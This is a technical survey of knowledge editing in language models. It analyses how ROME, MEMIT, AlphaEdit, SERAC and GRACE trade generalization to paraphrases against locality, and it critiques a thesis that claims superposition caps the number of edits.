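With the identity matrix, the share is the first component of the key. With the second matrix, C⁻¹k* is proportional to (1, −0.5), so the share is the first component minus half the second. The share is therefore 0.9 − 0.15 = 0.75 for the paraphrase and 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.20 for the neighbour.

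The second matrix describes text in which the two components tend to rise together, so the best guess for the first component is half the second. The share then counts only the part of the first component that the second doesn't predict. The second component predicts most of the neighbour's first component, so the neighbour's share falls by two thirds. The paraphrase's share falls by only a sixth.

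Whether the covariance term helps overall depends on how much of the written change is needed to turn "Paris" into "Rome". If half is enough, the identity matrix produces "Rome" for both the paraphrase and the neighbour, which is wrong for the neighbour, while the covariance matrix gets both right. If 80% is needed, the identity matrix gets both right and the covariance matrix gets the paraphrase wrong.

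Changing the size of the written change scales its effect on every input but keeps their shares in the same order. Suppose all inputs need the same amount of change to switch answers. If every paraphrase has a larger share than every neighbour, some size of change will switch all the paraphrases and none of the neighbours. If the two groups overlap, no size can do this. For example, if one neighbour has a share of 0.7 and one paraphrase has 0.6, any change large enough to switch the paraphrase also switches the neighbour. In a real model, inputs differ in how much change they can absorb because later layers respond to it differently, so an overlap makes errors likely but not certain. This may be why Takahashi and colleagues found very different damage in two groups of facts that had responded to an edit almost equally strongly.

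The covariance term doesn't protect every neighbour either. A neighbour with the key (0.6, −0.8) also has a share of 0.60 with the identity matrix, but its share rises to 1 with the covariance matrix. Such keys are rare in text where the two components rise together, so they have little influence on C. ROME minimizes the average disturbance, and in the example the average squared share over ordinary text falls from 1 to 0.75.

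The size of the change also matters, since an input with a share of 0.2 receives a fifth of the change that ROME or MEMIT writes. The learning rate that Ye and colleagues criticize produces unusually large vectors, so it probably increases the disturbance to every input with a nonzero share.

### Many edits, spread over several layers

ROME makes one edit at a time. MEMIT, which Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, designed for thousands of edits at once, doesn't require the layer to return each new value exactly. It adds the new associations to the same least-squares problem as the old ones, which leads to the update

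$$\Delta = R K_1^{\top}\,(C_0 + K_1K_1^{\top})^{-1}, \qquad C_0 = \lambda\,\mathbb{E}[kk^{\top}]$$

The columns of K₁ are the new keys, and the columns of R are the changes to write for them. The number λ, typically 15,000, sets how much weight the old associations get relative to the new ones.

For a single edit, the share of another input works out as

$$\frac{q}{1+q}\,s(k), \qquad q = k_*^{\top}C_0^{-1}k_*$$

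This is ROME's share multiplied by a factor below 1. Raising λ lowers q and shrinks every share, including the edited input's, by the same proportion. For example, when q = 4, the shares of 0.75 and 0.20 become 0.60 and 0.16. Adjusting λ can therefore trade generalization for locality, but it can't increase a paraphrase's share relative to a neighbour's.

After many edits, each input receives a weighted sum of all the written changes. Even when each contribution is small, together they can cause a disturbance that no single edit would. Many edits also raise the separate question of how many facts a layer can keep apart.

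MEMIT also spreads each change over several layers (layers 3 to 8 in GPT-J). It first calculates the total change needed at layer 8. Starting from the lowest layer, it writes a sixth of that change, then a fifth of what remains, and so on until it writes the rest at layer 8. It recomputes the keys after editing each layer, because an edit to one layer alters the inputs to the layers above. A single s(k) therefore can't describe the whole edit, but every layer uses a key from the last token of the subject's name, as ROME does.

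### Other facts about the same subject

A language model processes text from left to right, so the key at "Tower" can depend only on the words up to that point. The prompts "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Eiffel Tower has a height of" are identical up to "Tower", so they have exactly the same key there and receive the same share. That share is close to 1 but not exactly 1, because k* is an average over several openings.

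When the relation comes first, as in "How tall is the Eiffel Tower?", the key can differ a little. The formula then suggests roughly the following shares:

| Input | In scope? | Share of the written change |
|---|---|---|
| "Where does the Eiffel Tower stand?" | yes | near 1 |
| "Which country is the Eiffel Tower in?" | yes | near 1 |
| "How tall is the Eiffel Tower?" | no | near 1 |
| "Which city is the Louvre in?" | no | smaller |
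| "Which famous iron tower stands in Rome?" | yes | small, since the prompt doesn't name the tower |

No cut-off on the share of the change an input receives separates in-scope inputs from the others. The height question is out of scope but receives almost the whole change, while the question about an iron tower in Rome is in scope and receives little of it. Meng and colleagues acknowledge the second problem, noting that ROME's edits work in one direction, so changing both "The Space Needle is in Seattle" and "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle" would take two edits.

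Since the key can't distinguish the tower's height from its city, the value must. Later layers read the new vector at "Tower" and extract the attribute needed to complete the prompt. An ideal v* would produce "Rome" for the city, "Italy" for the country and "330 metres" for the height. The optimization rewards only the correct city, so it can also yield a v* that makes the model say "Rome" whenever the tower is mentioned.

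Ye and colleagues tested for this with EVOKE, a benchmark of false facts. One of its edits changes the origin of the musician Spike Hughes from London to Philadelphia. They then test another relation of the same subject with "The profession of Spike Hughes is", and the same relation of another subject with "Max Mosley originates from". The model makes an error if it assigns a higher probability to "Philadelphia" than to the correct answer, which is "musician" for Hughes and "London" for Mosley. The table gives the percentage of errors.

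| Model | Editor | Same subject, another relation | Another subject, same relation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | none | 2.2 | 10.4 |
| | fine-tuning | 88.2 | 92.2 |
| | MEND | 26.0 | 60.1 |
| | ROME | 57.4 | 15.5 |
| | MEMIT | 72.9 | 18.3 |
| Mistral-7B | none | 2.4 | 16.2 |
| | fine-tuning | 99.8 | 98.4 |
| | MEND | 24.0 | 50.0 |
| | ROME | 50.9 | 19.4 |
| | MEMIT | 70.3 | 21.2 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | none | 6.3 | 13.8 |
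| | fine-tuning | 91.7 | 93.1 |
| | MEND | 51.3 | 84.4 |
| | ROME | 67.3 | 18.4 |
| | MEMIT | 75.3 | 18.6 |

ROME and MEMIT, which write to the subject's key, cause most of their errors on the edited subject and raise the error rate on other subjects by only 3 to 8 points. MEND, which works from the gradient that fine-tuning would use, shows the reverse pattern in all three models. This is good evidence that damage concentrates on the edited subject because of the choice of key. The percentages don't measure how often an edited model would write "Philadelphia" as someone's profession, since a third answer could be more probable than the two being compared.

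The same mechanism may explain the "loud facts" that CounterFact+ measures. In "The Eiffel Tower is in Rome. The Louvre is in", the first sentence contains the edited key, so the layer writes nearly the full change there. Attention can then carry "Rome" to the end of the prompt, even if the Louvre's own key gets only a small share of the change. In EVOKE's version of this test, MEMIT raised Llama's error rate from 30.9% to 72.3%, although its edits did little damage to other subjects when the prompt didn't mention the edited one.

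### Two edits to one subject

A shared key also makes it hard to change two facts about the same subject. Suppose one edit moves the Eiffel Tower to Rome and the next changes its height to 500 metres. The layer can return only one value for each key, so the second edit replaces the value the first wrote, and the model keeps "Rome" only if the new value also encodes it. If MEMIT makes both edits in one batch, the least-squares solution is roughly the average of the two values, so each edit gets about half of the change it needs.

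Duan, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Related Knowledge Perturbation Matters*, found this interference in experiments. The problem is easy to miss on CounterFact, which averages only 1.1 edits per subject, so they built S²RKE, a benchmark with 4,503 subjects and an average of 4.9 edits for each. They tested six editors on three models, comparing edits to one subject with the same number of edits to different subjects. ROME, MEMIT and PMET did much worse when the edits shared a subject. Fine-tuning, MEND and an editor that changes individual neurons were barely affected, but they were less effective to begin with, so their performance had less room to fall.

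In a further test, the first edit in a sequence scored much lower when the last edit had the same subject than when it had a different one, which shows that later edits were overwriting earlier ones. Duan and colleagues also used MEMIT to make pairs of edits to GPT-J and compared the keys by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors pointing in the same direction and 0 for vectors at right angles. When both edits had the same subject, the similarity was close to 1 and the first edit succeeded far less often.

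In a separate test on GPT-J, they made one, two or three edits per subject while keeping the total number of edits fixed. Reliability and generalization fell with more edits per subject, but the score on neighbouring subjects stayed the same, so the usual locality test did not detect this interference.

### When the covariance term hurts

MEMIT-Merge, a variant of MEMIT, avoids overwriting by looking for a single value that conveys all the new facts about a subject. It works when the prompt has the same form as the edit request, but often fails when a user asks a question or gives an instruction. *Beyond the Covariance Trap* (Liu, Si and colleagues, 2026) attributes part of this failure to the matrix C.

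They compared two distances in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, using 200 samples from S²RKE. The tolerance radius R is the largest amount of random noise that the new value can absorb while the model still gives the right answer at least about 90% of the time. The deviation D is how far the effect of the edit shifts when the prompt changes from a statement to another form:

$$D = \lVert \Delta W(\tilde{k} - k_o) \rVert$$

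Here ΔW is the change to the weights, k_o is the subject's key in the original statement and k̃ is its key in the reworded prompt. Liu and colleagues expect the edit to carry over when D is no larger than R.

The radius was about 92.9 for a single edit but only 23.3 when one value had to convey several facts. The facts pulled the value in nearly unrelated directions during optimization, which left little tolerance for error. The average deviation was 26.1, slightly more than the smaller radius. When Liu and colleagues replaced C with the identity matrix, the deviation fell to 17.4.

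The two-component example shows how this can happen. For a single key, D is the difference between two shares, multiplied by the length of the written change. A paraphrase with a share of 0.90 misses a tenth of the change, and one with a share of 0.75 misses a quarter. The covariance matrix in the example makes the deviation two and a half times as large because the paraphrase differs from the edited key in a way that C⁻¹ magnifies.

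Rewording changed the keys very little. The cosine similarity between a subject's keys in statements, questions and instructions was 0.88 to 0.92, compared with about 0.04 between the keys of different subjects. Liu and colleagues conclude that C is unnecessary because the keys of different subjects already barely overlap. Their editor, RoSE, uses the identity matrix instead and trains each value on several wordings. On Qwen, RoSE had higher accuracy on paraphrases than MEMIT-Merge (63.8% compared with 52.8%) and only slightly lower locality (63.3% compared with 63.8%).

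The measurements are more convincing than the accompanying proof. The proof assumes that, after multiplication by C⁻¹, the difference between the two keys has almost no overlap with the edited key, but that would make the deviation close to zero, not large. Replacing C also changes how heavily the old associations count in MEMIT's formula, so the drop from 26.1 to 17.4 may not come only from removing the correlations between components.

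C may still be necessary for locality, because an average similarity of 0.04 between subjects doesn't rule out a much higher similarity between close neighbours such as the Eiffel Tower and the Louvre. Small overlaps could also matter when one layer receives thousands of edits. The results do show that the covariance term reduces generalization, and that it may improve locality only slightly for edits like those in S²RKE.

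### Leakage rises with similarity

The formula implies that an edit should disturb a fact more if the model represents it similarly to the edited fact. *Repeated Shared Access Enables Grokking* (Niu, 2026) measured this in small models trained from scratch on about 40,000 invented facts. The main model had a memory of 128 small networks, called experts. For each query, a router picked two experts, one of which usually contributed nearly all of the memory's output. Each expert stored about 312 facts, so an edit to one fact could affect the others in the same expert.

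The edits changed about 0.1% of answers to randomly chosen unrelated questions. They changed many more answers about facts in the same expert, and the rate rose with the cosine similarity between the hidden states of the two facts:

| Cosine similarity with the edited fact | Facts whose answer changed |
|---|---|
| 0 to 0.2 | 5% |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | 21% |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 50% |

This is the pattern s(k) predicts, although the table uses the similarity of hidden states rather than keys. The result also comes from one small architecture and covers only facts that share an expert.

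Niu also varied how much of the expert each edit changed. An expert's weight matrix has 320 rows, one for each component of the key. Changing all of them amounts to a ROME-style update without the covariance term, so another fact's share of the change depends on its whole key. If an edit changes only the row for the largest component of the edited key, the share depends only on that component of the other fact's key. Across five training runs, one-row edits changed 6% to 30% of the other facts in the expert, and 320-row edits changed 78% to 92%. Both kinds of edit always succeeded on the edited fact and updated about 99% of its two-step consequences, so most of the extra leakage from the larger edits brought no benefit in this model.

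Niu then compared the memory model with an ordinary transformer trained on the same facts, using questions that both models had answered correctly before the edit, including some that the memory model had answered with less confidence. After successful edits, the memory model gave the right new answer to 86% of two-step questions, like the one about which country the Eiffel Tower's city is in, and changed 1.5% of unrelated facts. The ordinary transformer changed no unrelated facts but updated only 1.4% of the two-step answers.

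The memory model answers a two-step question by looking up each fact in turn, in the same places it uses for direct questions about them. It can therefore use an edited first fact in the second step. The ordinary transformer had probably memorized many of the two-step answers separately, so the edit did not change them.

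## Whether the conflict can be proved unavoidable

Editing a fact about the Eiffel Tower can disturb facts about the Louvre because the two subjects' keys overlap. If the keys of all the facts in a layer were orthogonal to each other, every other fact's share s(k) of the written change would be zero, so an editor could change one fact without affecting the rest. Some researchers argue that language models can't store their facts this way, so editing must always do some damage.

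### More facts than dimensions

A space with d dimensions has at most d directions at right angles to one another, so if a layer stores more than d facts, some of their keys must overlap. Researchers call this superposition, where a network represents more features than it has dimensions by giving them directions that are only nearly at right angles.

Three facts with two-component keys show the consequence. Suppose the keys are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), and an editor wants to change only the first fact. Each fact's share of the change is a times the first component of its key plus b times the second. The second fact keeps its old output only if b is 0, and the third then keeps its output only if a is also 0. If both are 0, the first fact doesn't change either. If a is set to 1 so that the first fact changes fully, the least-squares choice for b is −0.29, which gives the other two facts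 shares of −0.29 and 0.37.

The same holds in any number of dimensions. If the keys of the other facts span the space, meaning that every possible key is a weighted sum of them, any nonzero update changes at least one of those facts.

### Measured overlap between facts

Hu, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge in Superposition*, measured how much the keys of real facts overlap. They chose 128 facts from CounterFact and recorded each subject's key in every layer of eleven models from the GPT-2, GPT-J, Pythia and Llama families. For each pair of facts, they calculated what share of a ROME edit to one would also apply to the other, including the covariance adjustment.

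Every layer had some overlap. Most shares were close to zero, but a few were large, and larger models had more of their shares near zero. In the first layer of the smallest GPT-2, the share was 0.61 for the phones Nokia N70 and Nokia N80, and 0.98 for the writers Vladimir Mayakovsky and Vladimir Bukovsky.

The disturbances from successive edits add up. When Hu and colleagues repeatedly edited GPT-J with ROME, the model's confidence in unrelated facts fell until it could no longer reproduce them. They conclude that superposition is the fundamental reason long sequences of edits fail.

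The measurements are good evidence that keys overlap, but weaker evidence that the conflict is unavoidable. Each of these layers has enough dimensions for 128 keys at right angles to each other, so overlap among 128 facts doesn't show that the layer has run out of room. Some of the most striking cases also have a simpler explanation. In GPT-J's first layer, the share was 1.00 for Mayakovsky and Bukovsky, and also for "Windows 8.1" and "Mac OS X 10.1". Hu and colleagues suggest that the model treats such facts as closely related. But GPT-J's first MLP runs in parallel with attention, before any information from earlier tokens reaches it, so its key depends only on the last token of the name. The two surnames probably end in the same token, as do the two version numbers. ROME edits later layers, where the key can reflect the whole name.

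### A ceiling of 13 edits

In *The Deterministic Horizon*, a doctoral thesis from May 2026, Dongxin Guo tries to derive a limit on all weight editing from superposition. For the theorem, Guo assumes that a layer stores n facts in d dimensions, with α = n/d above 1. Guo also assumes that the keys have length 1 and that no two overlap by more than c/√d. For Llama-2 7B, Guo uses d = 4,096, α ≈ 2.1 and c ≈ 1.10, which limits the overlap to 1.7%.

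Let v be the old value of the edited fact and v′ the new one. The theorem states that an edit with "perfect generalisation" disturbs the average other fact by at least

$$\frac{c}{\sqrt{d}}\,\lVert v' - v\rVert\left(1 - \frac{1}{\alpha}\right)$$

The proof has five steps:

1. The smallest update that writes the new value disturbs every other fact in proportion to the overlap between the two keys, which Guo takes to be about c/√d.
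2. The editor can add a correction that leaves the edited fact alone. The correction has d − 1 free directions, but there are n − 1 disturbances to cancel.
3. Since n is greater than d, no correction can cancel them all. Guo counts n − d facts as still disturbed, which is a fraction of about 1 − 1/α.
4. Multiplying this fraction by the disturbance from step 1 gives the bound. For Llama-2 7B, it is about 0.9% of the written change.
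5. Adding up K edits of average size η, until the total reaches a tolerance τ, gives the ceiling.

$$K^* = \frac{\tau\sqrt{d}}{c\,\eta\,(1 - 1/\alpha)}$$

With η ≈ 0.87 and τ = 0.1, the ceiling for Llama-2 7B is 12.8 edits.

Guo tested the prediction by editing Llama-2 7B and checking how many of 5,000 facts from the quiz dataset TriviaQA it retained. The table gives percentages.

| Edits | ROME: successful edits | ROME: facts retained | MEMIT: successful edits | MEMIT: facts retained |
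|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98.6 | 99.1 | 97.9 | 99.4 |
| 10 | 94.3 | 90.8 | 95.1 | 94.7 |
| 15 | 90.7 | 84.1 | 92.8 | 90.4 |
| 25 | 84.9 | 74.3 | 89.2 | 83.7 |
| 50 | 76.2 | 58.1 | 84.1 | 72.9 |

ROME's retention fell below 90% between 10 and 15 edits, close to the prediction. Observed limits in other models also matched, from 5 edits in the smallest GPT-2 to 14 in Mistral-7B. However, Guo chose the tolerance τ to mark the point where retention measurably declines, so the numerical match is partly due to that choice. Values of τ from 0.05 to 0.15 would give predicted limits from 6 to 19 edits.

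The prediction for MEMIT was much less accurate. Guo multiplies the ceiling by the number of edited layers, which gives 38 edits for MEMIT on three layers. The thesis puts the observed limit at about 25, but according to the table, retention fell below 90% soon after 15 edits.

### What the proof establishes

The core of the proof is sound. As in the two-component example, if the other keys span the space, any edit must change the layer's output for at least one of them. This applies to every method that changes one linear layer and leaves the keys unchanged.

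But in this report's terms, the theorem concerns reliability (writing one fact) and locality (preserving the others), so it doesn't establish a conflict between generalization and locality. Guo's condition for "perfect generalisation" requires only that the layer return the new value for the edited key. It doesn't cover paraphrases or consequences of the edited fact, so an edited model could meet it and still answer "Paris" to every rewording of the question about the Eiffel Tower.

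The assumption about overlap also excludes the cases that matter most for edit scope. It requires that no two keys overlap by more than 1.7%, but the study that introduced the editor RoSE found far more overlap between different wordings about one subject. Even between different subjects, the average overlap was above 1.7%.

Steps 1 and 3 of the proof also need repair. The assumption sets a maximum for the overlap, but step 1 uses the same number as a minimum. The best correction spreads the remaining error over all the facts, whereas step 3 suggests that it cancels some disturbances completely and leaves others alone.

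### How large the unavoidable leakage is

A direct calculation avoids both problems. Write sⱼ for the share of fact j, and choose the update that gives the edited fact i a share of 1 and makes the sum of squared shares over all other facts as small as possible. Least squares gives

$$\min \sum_{j \ne i} s_j^2 = \frac{1}{h_i} - 1, \qquad h_i = k_i^{\top}C^{-1}k_i, \qquad C = \sum_j k_jk_j^{\top}$$

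In the two-component example, h is 0.82 for the first fact, so the minimum is 0.22, which matches 0.29² + 0.37².

The values of h for all n facts add up to d. If the keys are random, each h is therefore close to d/n, or 1/α, and the minimum is about α − 1. Dividing by the n − 1 other facts and taking the square root gives the typical share of another fact:

$$\sqrt{\frac{\alpha - 1}{n - 1}} \approx \sqrt{\frac{1 - 1/\alpha}{d}}$$

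For d = 4,096 and α = 2.1, this is 0.011, so an ideal edit disturbs a typical other fact by about 1% of the written change. Keys in real models aren't random, and editing some facts can cause much less disturbance than editing others. But when the squared disturbance is averaged over every possible choice of edited fact, no arrangement of the keys gives a smaller average.

Guo's estimate for a single edit is therefore about right. The ceiling of 13 depends on a further step, which adds the disturbances from separate edits as if they all pushed in the same direction. If they push in unrelated directions, K of them together are only about √K times as large as one. Hu and colleagues found shares centred on zero, so pushes in opposite directions should often cancel. The proof in the thesis itself gives the variance of the total as K(1 − 1/α)c²/d, which grows in proportion to K. Multiplying by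 η², taking the square root and setting the result equal to τ gives

$$K = \frac{\tau^2 d}{c^2\eta^2(1 - 1/\alpha)} = \frac{0.01 \times 4096}{1.21 \times 0.757 \times 0.524} \approx 85$$

With the same constants, the ceiling rises from 13 edits to 85, and it now grows in proportion to d instead of √d.

ROME failed near 13 edits in Guo's tests, so the larger figure isn't a better forecast for it. The observed limits also grew more like √d than d across the models Guo tested. The calculation shows only that superposition doesn't force a limit of 13. Guo derives the ceiling from Markov's inequality, which puts an upper bound on the probability of a large disturbance. That bound can show that a certain number of edits is probably safe, but not that more edits must do harm, so neither number is a proved maximum.

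The value of d is also doubtful. Guo uses 4,096, the length of the hidden states in Llama-2 7B, but the keys that ROME edits have 11,008 components. At Guo's value of d, a ratio of 2.1 means about 8,600 facts, which would fit into 11,008 dimensions without overlap. The model surely stores more facts than that, so its layers may well be crowded, but the formula doesn't use a measurement of the layer that ROME changes.

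A disturbed fact isn't necessarily lost, because the model still answers "Paris" for the Louvre as long as "Paris" remains the most probable answer. *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories* (2024) analyses a memory that has random, overlapping keys and returns the highest-scoring answer. Apart from logarithmic factors, this memory can store close to as many facts as it has parameters. For a d × d matrix, the number of facts grows roughly as d², far faster than √d. *Learning to Recall with Transformers Beyond Orthogonal Embeddings* (2026) adds that keys strictly at right angles would store fewer facts than the maximum possible. These results concern how much a memory can hold, not how well it survives a sequence of edits, but they show that overlap alone doesn't imply a small limit.

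### Editors that report thousands of edits

Several editors have made far more than 13 or 85 edits. MEMIT (Meng and colleagues) wrote 10,000 facts into GPT-J in one batch. *AlphaEdit* (Fang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) made 2,000 edits in batches of 100, with an editor that tries to keep each change away from the directions that stored keys occupy. *LOKI* (Eskandar, Sirera Perelló and colleagues, 2026) made 1,000 edits one at a time with a related method that also chooses different layers for each edit. *UltraEdit* (Gu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) made 2 million edits.

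These numbers are hard to compare because each study counts something different as retained:

| Editor and model | Edits | What counts as retained | Before editing (%) | After editing (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT, GPT-J | 10,000 from zsRE | correct answers to random unrelated questions | 27.0 | 26.6 |
| MEMIT, GPT-J | 10,000 from CounterFact | neighbouring subjects whose correct answer is more probable than the new one | 83.5 | 73.7 |
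| AlphaEdit, Llama 3 8B | 2,000 from CounterFact | the same | 89.5 | 67.9 |
| LOKI, Llama 3 8B | 1,000 from zsRE | unchanged answers to unrelated questions | 100 | 88 |
| UltraEdit, Llama 3 8B | 2 million from its own benchmark | expected answers to unrelated questions | not given | 78.1 |

MEMIT appears almost harmless on random questions, but it lost nearly ten points on neighbouring subjects. AlphaEdit lost more than 21 points on neighbouring subjects, although its score on unrelated zsRE questions didn't fall.

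The UltraEdit figure is the hardest to interpret, because the same score rose by more than nine points, from 68.7% after 20,000 edits, as the number of edits grew a hundredfold. A score that measured only preservation would be unlikely to rise with more edits. The edits are true facts from Wikidata, so they may also have taught the model the kind of answer the questions expect. Gu and colleagues tested general abilities, such as recognising paraphrases, only up to 20,000 edits. UltraEdit left these abilities almost unchanged, while AlphaEdit seriously damaged them. On Mistral-7B, 20,000 edits with AlphaEdit reduced reliability, generalization and locality on zsRE to zero.

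MEMIT's batch of 10,000 doesn't strictly contradict the thesis, because Guo allows a larger budget for facts that an editor writes together. Eskandar and colleagues made each edit separately, so their tests are closer to Guo's. The table gives the percentage of unrelated answers that stayed the same in Llama 3 8B.

| Editor | 10 edits | 100 edits | 1,000 edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 41 | 2 | 2 |
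| MEMIT | 73 | 1 | 0 |
| AlphaEdit | 98 | 94 | 65 |
| LOKI | 98 | 96 | 88 |

AlphaEdit changes five layers in this model, so Guo's rule for several layers would give it a budget of about 64 edits. It still preserved 94% of unrelated answers after 100 edits. A budget of 85 edits per layer would total about 425, which is consistent with a score above 90% at 100 edits and well below 90% at 1,000. This is weak evidence, because the range from 100 to 1,000 edits is wide and the test differs from Guo's.

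MEMIT and AlphaEdit change the same layers of the same model, so they start with the same keys and the same overlap. After 100 edits, MEMIT had destroyed almost everything and AlphaEdit very little. Superposition therefore can't be the only reason MEMIT failed so early. Much of the damage must come from how MEMIT calculates its changes.

The basic result about superposition still applies to AlphaEdit. Fang and colleagues prove that their method leaves preserved facts unchanged, but the proof requires some directions that no stored key occupies. They acknowledge in a footnote that real models rarely have completely empty directions, so AlphaEdit uses ones that the keys occupy only slightly. Eskandar and colleagues make the same point about AlphaEdit. Edits therefore still affect preserved facts slightly, and these effects may add up over thousands of edits.

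### Paraphrases against neighbours

Superposition creates a conflict between writing a fact and preserving every other fact exactly. The unavoidable disturbance from each edit is small and spread across all the stored facts. Showing that an edit can't both generalize to paraphrases and leave neighbouring facts alone would need a different proof, because an edit can avoid disturbing a few particular neighbours by disturbing other facts slightly more.

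In the earlier two-component example, the edited key was (1, 0), the paraphrase (0.9, 0.3) and the neighbour (0.6, 0.8). An update with a = 1 and b = −0.75 gives the edited fact its full share, the neighbour zero and the paraphrase 0.675. With only two components, no update can also raise the paraphrase to 1. Real keys have thousands of components, while a CounterFact record has only one edited prompt, two paraphrases and ten neighbourhood prompts. An update to such a layer can give the edited prompt and both paraphrases a full share and the neighbourhood prompts none, unless some of the keys are weighted sums of the others.

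Sparing a closer neighbour causes a larger increase in the smallest possible sum of squared shares, which includes the edited fact's own share. Suppose the neighbour would normally receive a share ρ, and its key is as long as the edited fact's key after the covariance adjustment. Forcing the neighbour's share to zero then multiplies this smallest sum by 1/(1 − ρ²). The factor is only 1.04 for a share of 0.2, but it is 5.3 for 0.9 and about 50 for 0.99.

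A clash is certain only when a paraphrase's key is a weighted sum of the neighbours' keys. The paraphrase's share is then the same weighted sum of the neighbours' shares, so if all of theirs are zero, its share is zero too. Neither Hu and colleagues nor Guo tested how often this happens in a real model. The low average similarity between the keys of different subjects suggests it is rare.

Other facts about the edited subject are a harder case. Prompts about the tower's city and its height can have the same key, in which case no change to the weights at that point can give them different shares of the edit. This limit is strict, but it results from choosing to edit at the subject's last token.

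## Editors that decide for each input whether the edit applies

An editor can store an edit separately, instead of changing weights that many facts share, and compare each new input with it. If the editor classifies the input as in scope, it supplies the new fact. Otherwise, the original model answers as before. The answer to an out-of-scope input can therefore change only when the editor wrongly classifies that input as in scope.

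### How SERAC answers a question

SERAC, which Mitchell and colleagues introduced in 2022 along with their wider definition of scope, puts three parts around an unchanged model f:

- The edit memory is a list of edit requests, stored as text.
- The scope classifier g takes a stored edit z and a new input x, and estimates the probability that x is in the scope of z.
- The counterfactual model h is a small language model that reads the edit and the input together and answers as if the edit were true.

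For each new input, SERAC runs the classifier on every stored edit and picks the edit z* with the highest probability β. The answer is then

$$\tilde f(x) = \begin{cases} f(x) & \text{if } \beta < 0.5 \\ h(z^*, x) & \text{if } \beta \ge 0.5 \end{cases}$$

Suppose the memory contains the edit that moves the Eiffel Tower to Rome, and a user asks, "True or false: the Eiffel Tower is in Paris". The classifier should return more than 0.5, and the counterfactual model, which receives both the edit and the question as input, should answer "false". For the question about the Louvre, the classifier should return less than 0.5, and the original model answers "Paris".

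Mitchell and colleagues trained the two networks separately. The classifier learned from pairs of an edit and an input, labeled 1 if the input was in scope and 0 otherwise. The counterfactual model learned only from in-scope inputs and their correct answers. Neither network needs access to the edited model's weights, so the same SERAC editor worked almost equally well on T5 models of several sizes.

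The standard classifier converts the edit and the input into separate learned vectors and treats the negative squared distance between them as the logarithm of the probability that the edit applies. The probability is 0.5 at a distance of √(ln 2), or about 0.83, so each edit in effect applies to inputs whose vectors lie within that distance of its own. A slower version uses cross-attention to read the two texts together, which lets it compare them word by word.

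### Where SERAC's errors came from

QA-hard, one of the tests for SERAC, starts from the edits in zsRE. Mitchell and colleagues used one program to generate questions that follow from each edit, and another to turn the question and an answer into a true-or-false statement. For the false statements, the program inserted a randomly chosen wrong answer. They took the out-of-scope questions from the 100 questions closest in meaning to the edit, but skipped the nearest 50 because some of those might be rewordings. This reduces labeling errors but also removes some of the most difficult out-of-scope questions.

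The fact-checking test uses VitaminC, a dataset with more than 400,000 claims, each paired with a sentence of evidence from Wikipedia. The evidence serves as the edit. A claim is in scope if the evidence shows it to be true or false. If the evidence is about the same topic but doesn't settle the claim, the claim is a hard out-of-scope input. (The formula in the paper appears to swap two of the labels, which would put contradicted claims out of scope, but the printed examples fit the reading given here.)

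The table shows the results for ten simultaneous edits. Higher edit success is better, and so is lower drawdown, which is one minus locality.

| Editor | QA-hard: success | QA-hard: drawdown | Fact-checking: success | Fact-checking: drawdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| fine-tuning | 0.321 | 0.109 | 0.601 | 0.002 |
| MEND | 0.478 | 0.255 | 0.598 | 0.021 |
| lookup table | 0.515 | 0.132 | 0.565 | 0.010 |
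| SERAC's classifier, original model answers | 0.278 | 0.027 | 0.627 | 0.010 |
| SERAC | 0.913 | 0.028 | 0.877 | 0.051 |

The lookup table returns the stored answer whenever the model's internal vector for an input is close enough to the stored one, so it can't answer "false" to a question about an edit whose stored answer is "Rome". In the fourth row, the original model receives the edit in its prompt. The T5 model in this test mostly failed to use the edit, although newer models follow their prompts much better.

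SERAC's design allows errors of scope to be measured separately from errors of answering. On hard in-scope questions in QA-hard, the classifier was right 85.5% of the time and the counterfactual model 98.7%. On easy ones, the figures were 98.5% and 99.6%. If easy and hard questions are equally common, a perfect classifier would have raised edit success from 0.91 to 0.99, while a perfect counterfactual model would have raised it only to 0.92.

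In fact-checking, the classifier accepted 90.9% of in-scope claims and the counterfactual model answered 87.5% correctly, so answering these claims was slightly more error-prone than recognizing them. But the classifier's accuracy on hard out-of-scope claims was only 70.6%, by far the weakest result in either test. These mistakes matter because the counterfactual model isn't trained on out-of-scope inputs. In QA-hard, the model correctly answered 12.3% of easy out-of-scope inputs and 4.2% of hard ones.

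### The tradeoff as a choice of threshold

With a cut-off below 0.5, SERAC would accept more inputs about the consequences of an edit, but also more questions about the Louvre. An editor that accepts more in-scope inputs usually also accepts more out-of-scope ones, unless it gets better at telling them apart. Its generalization is the share of in-scope inputs it accepts multiplied by how often it then answers correctly. Its locality can fall by at most the share of out-of-scope inputs it accepts by mistake.

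Suppose an editor applies an edit to every input within some distance of the edit. Suppose also that the distances of paraphrases follow a bell curve with an average of 4 and a standard deviation of 1, and that the distances of neighbouring subjects follow a similar curve with a higher average. The table gives the percentages that the editor gets right if it always answers the inputs within that distance correctly.

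| Threshold | Paraphrases accepted | Neighbours rejected, average distance 6 | Neighbours rejected, average distance 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 50 | 98 | 99.9 |
| 5 | 84 | 84 | 98 |
| 5.5 | 93 | 69 | 93 |
| 6 | 98 | 50 | 84 |

When the neighbours are at an average distance of 6, no threshold classifies more than 84% of each group correctly. Changing the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. Moving the neighbours one unit further away raises the limit to 93%. A better distance measure can therefore improve both generalization and locality.

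*Aging with GRACE* (Hartvigsen, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues, 2022) uses an explicit radius as the threshold for applying an edit. For each edit, GRACE stores a key, the edited prompt's internal vector at one layer of the model, and trains a value that makes the model give the new answer. When the vector for a new input falls within the radius of the nearest key, GRACE replaces the layer's output with that key's value. A larger starting radius makes edits more general but interferes more with unrelated inputs.

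GRACE also adjusts the radii as edits arrive. If a new edit lands near an old one with the same answer, GRACE enlarges the old radius to cover both. If the answers differ, it sets both radii to half the distance between the keys. On T5, this let Hartvigsen and colleagues store 1,000 zsRE edits with only 137 keys.

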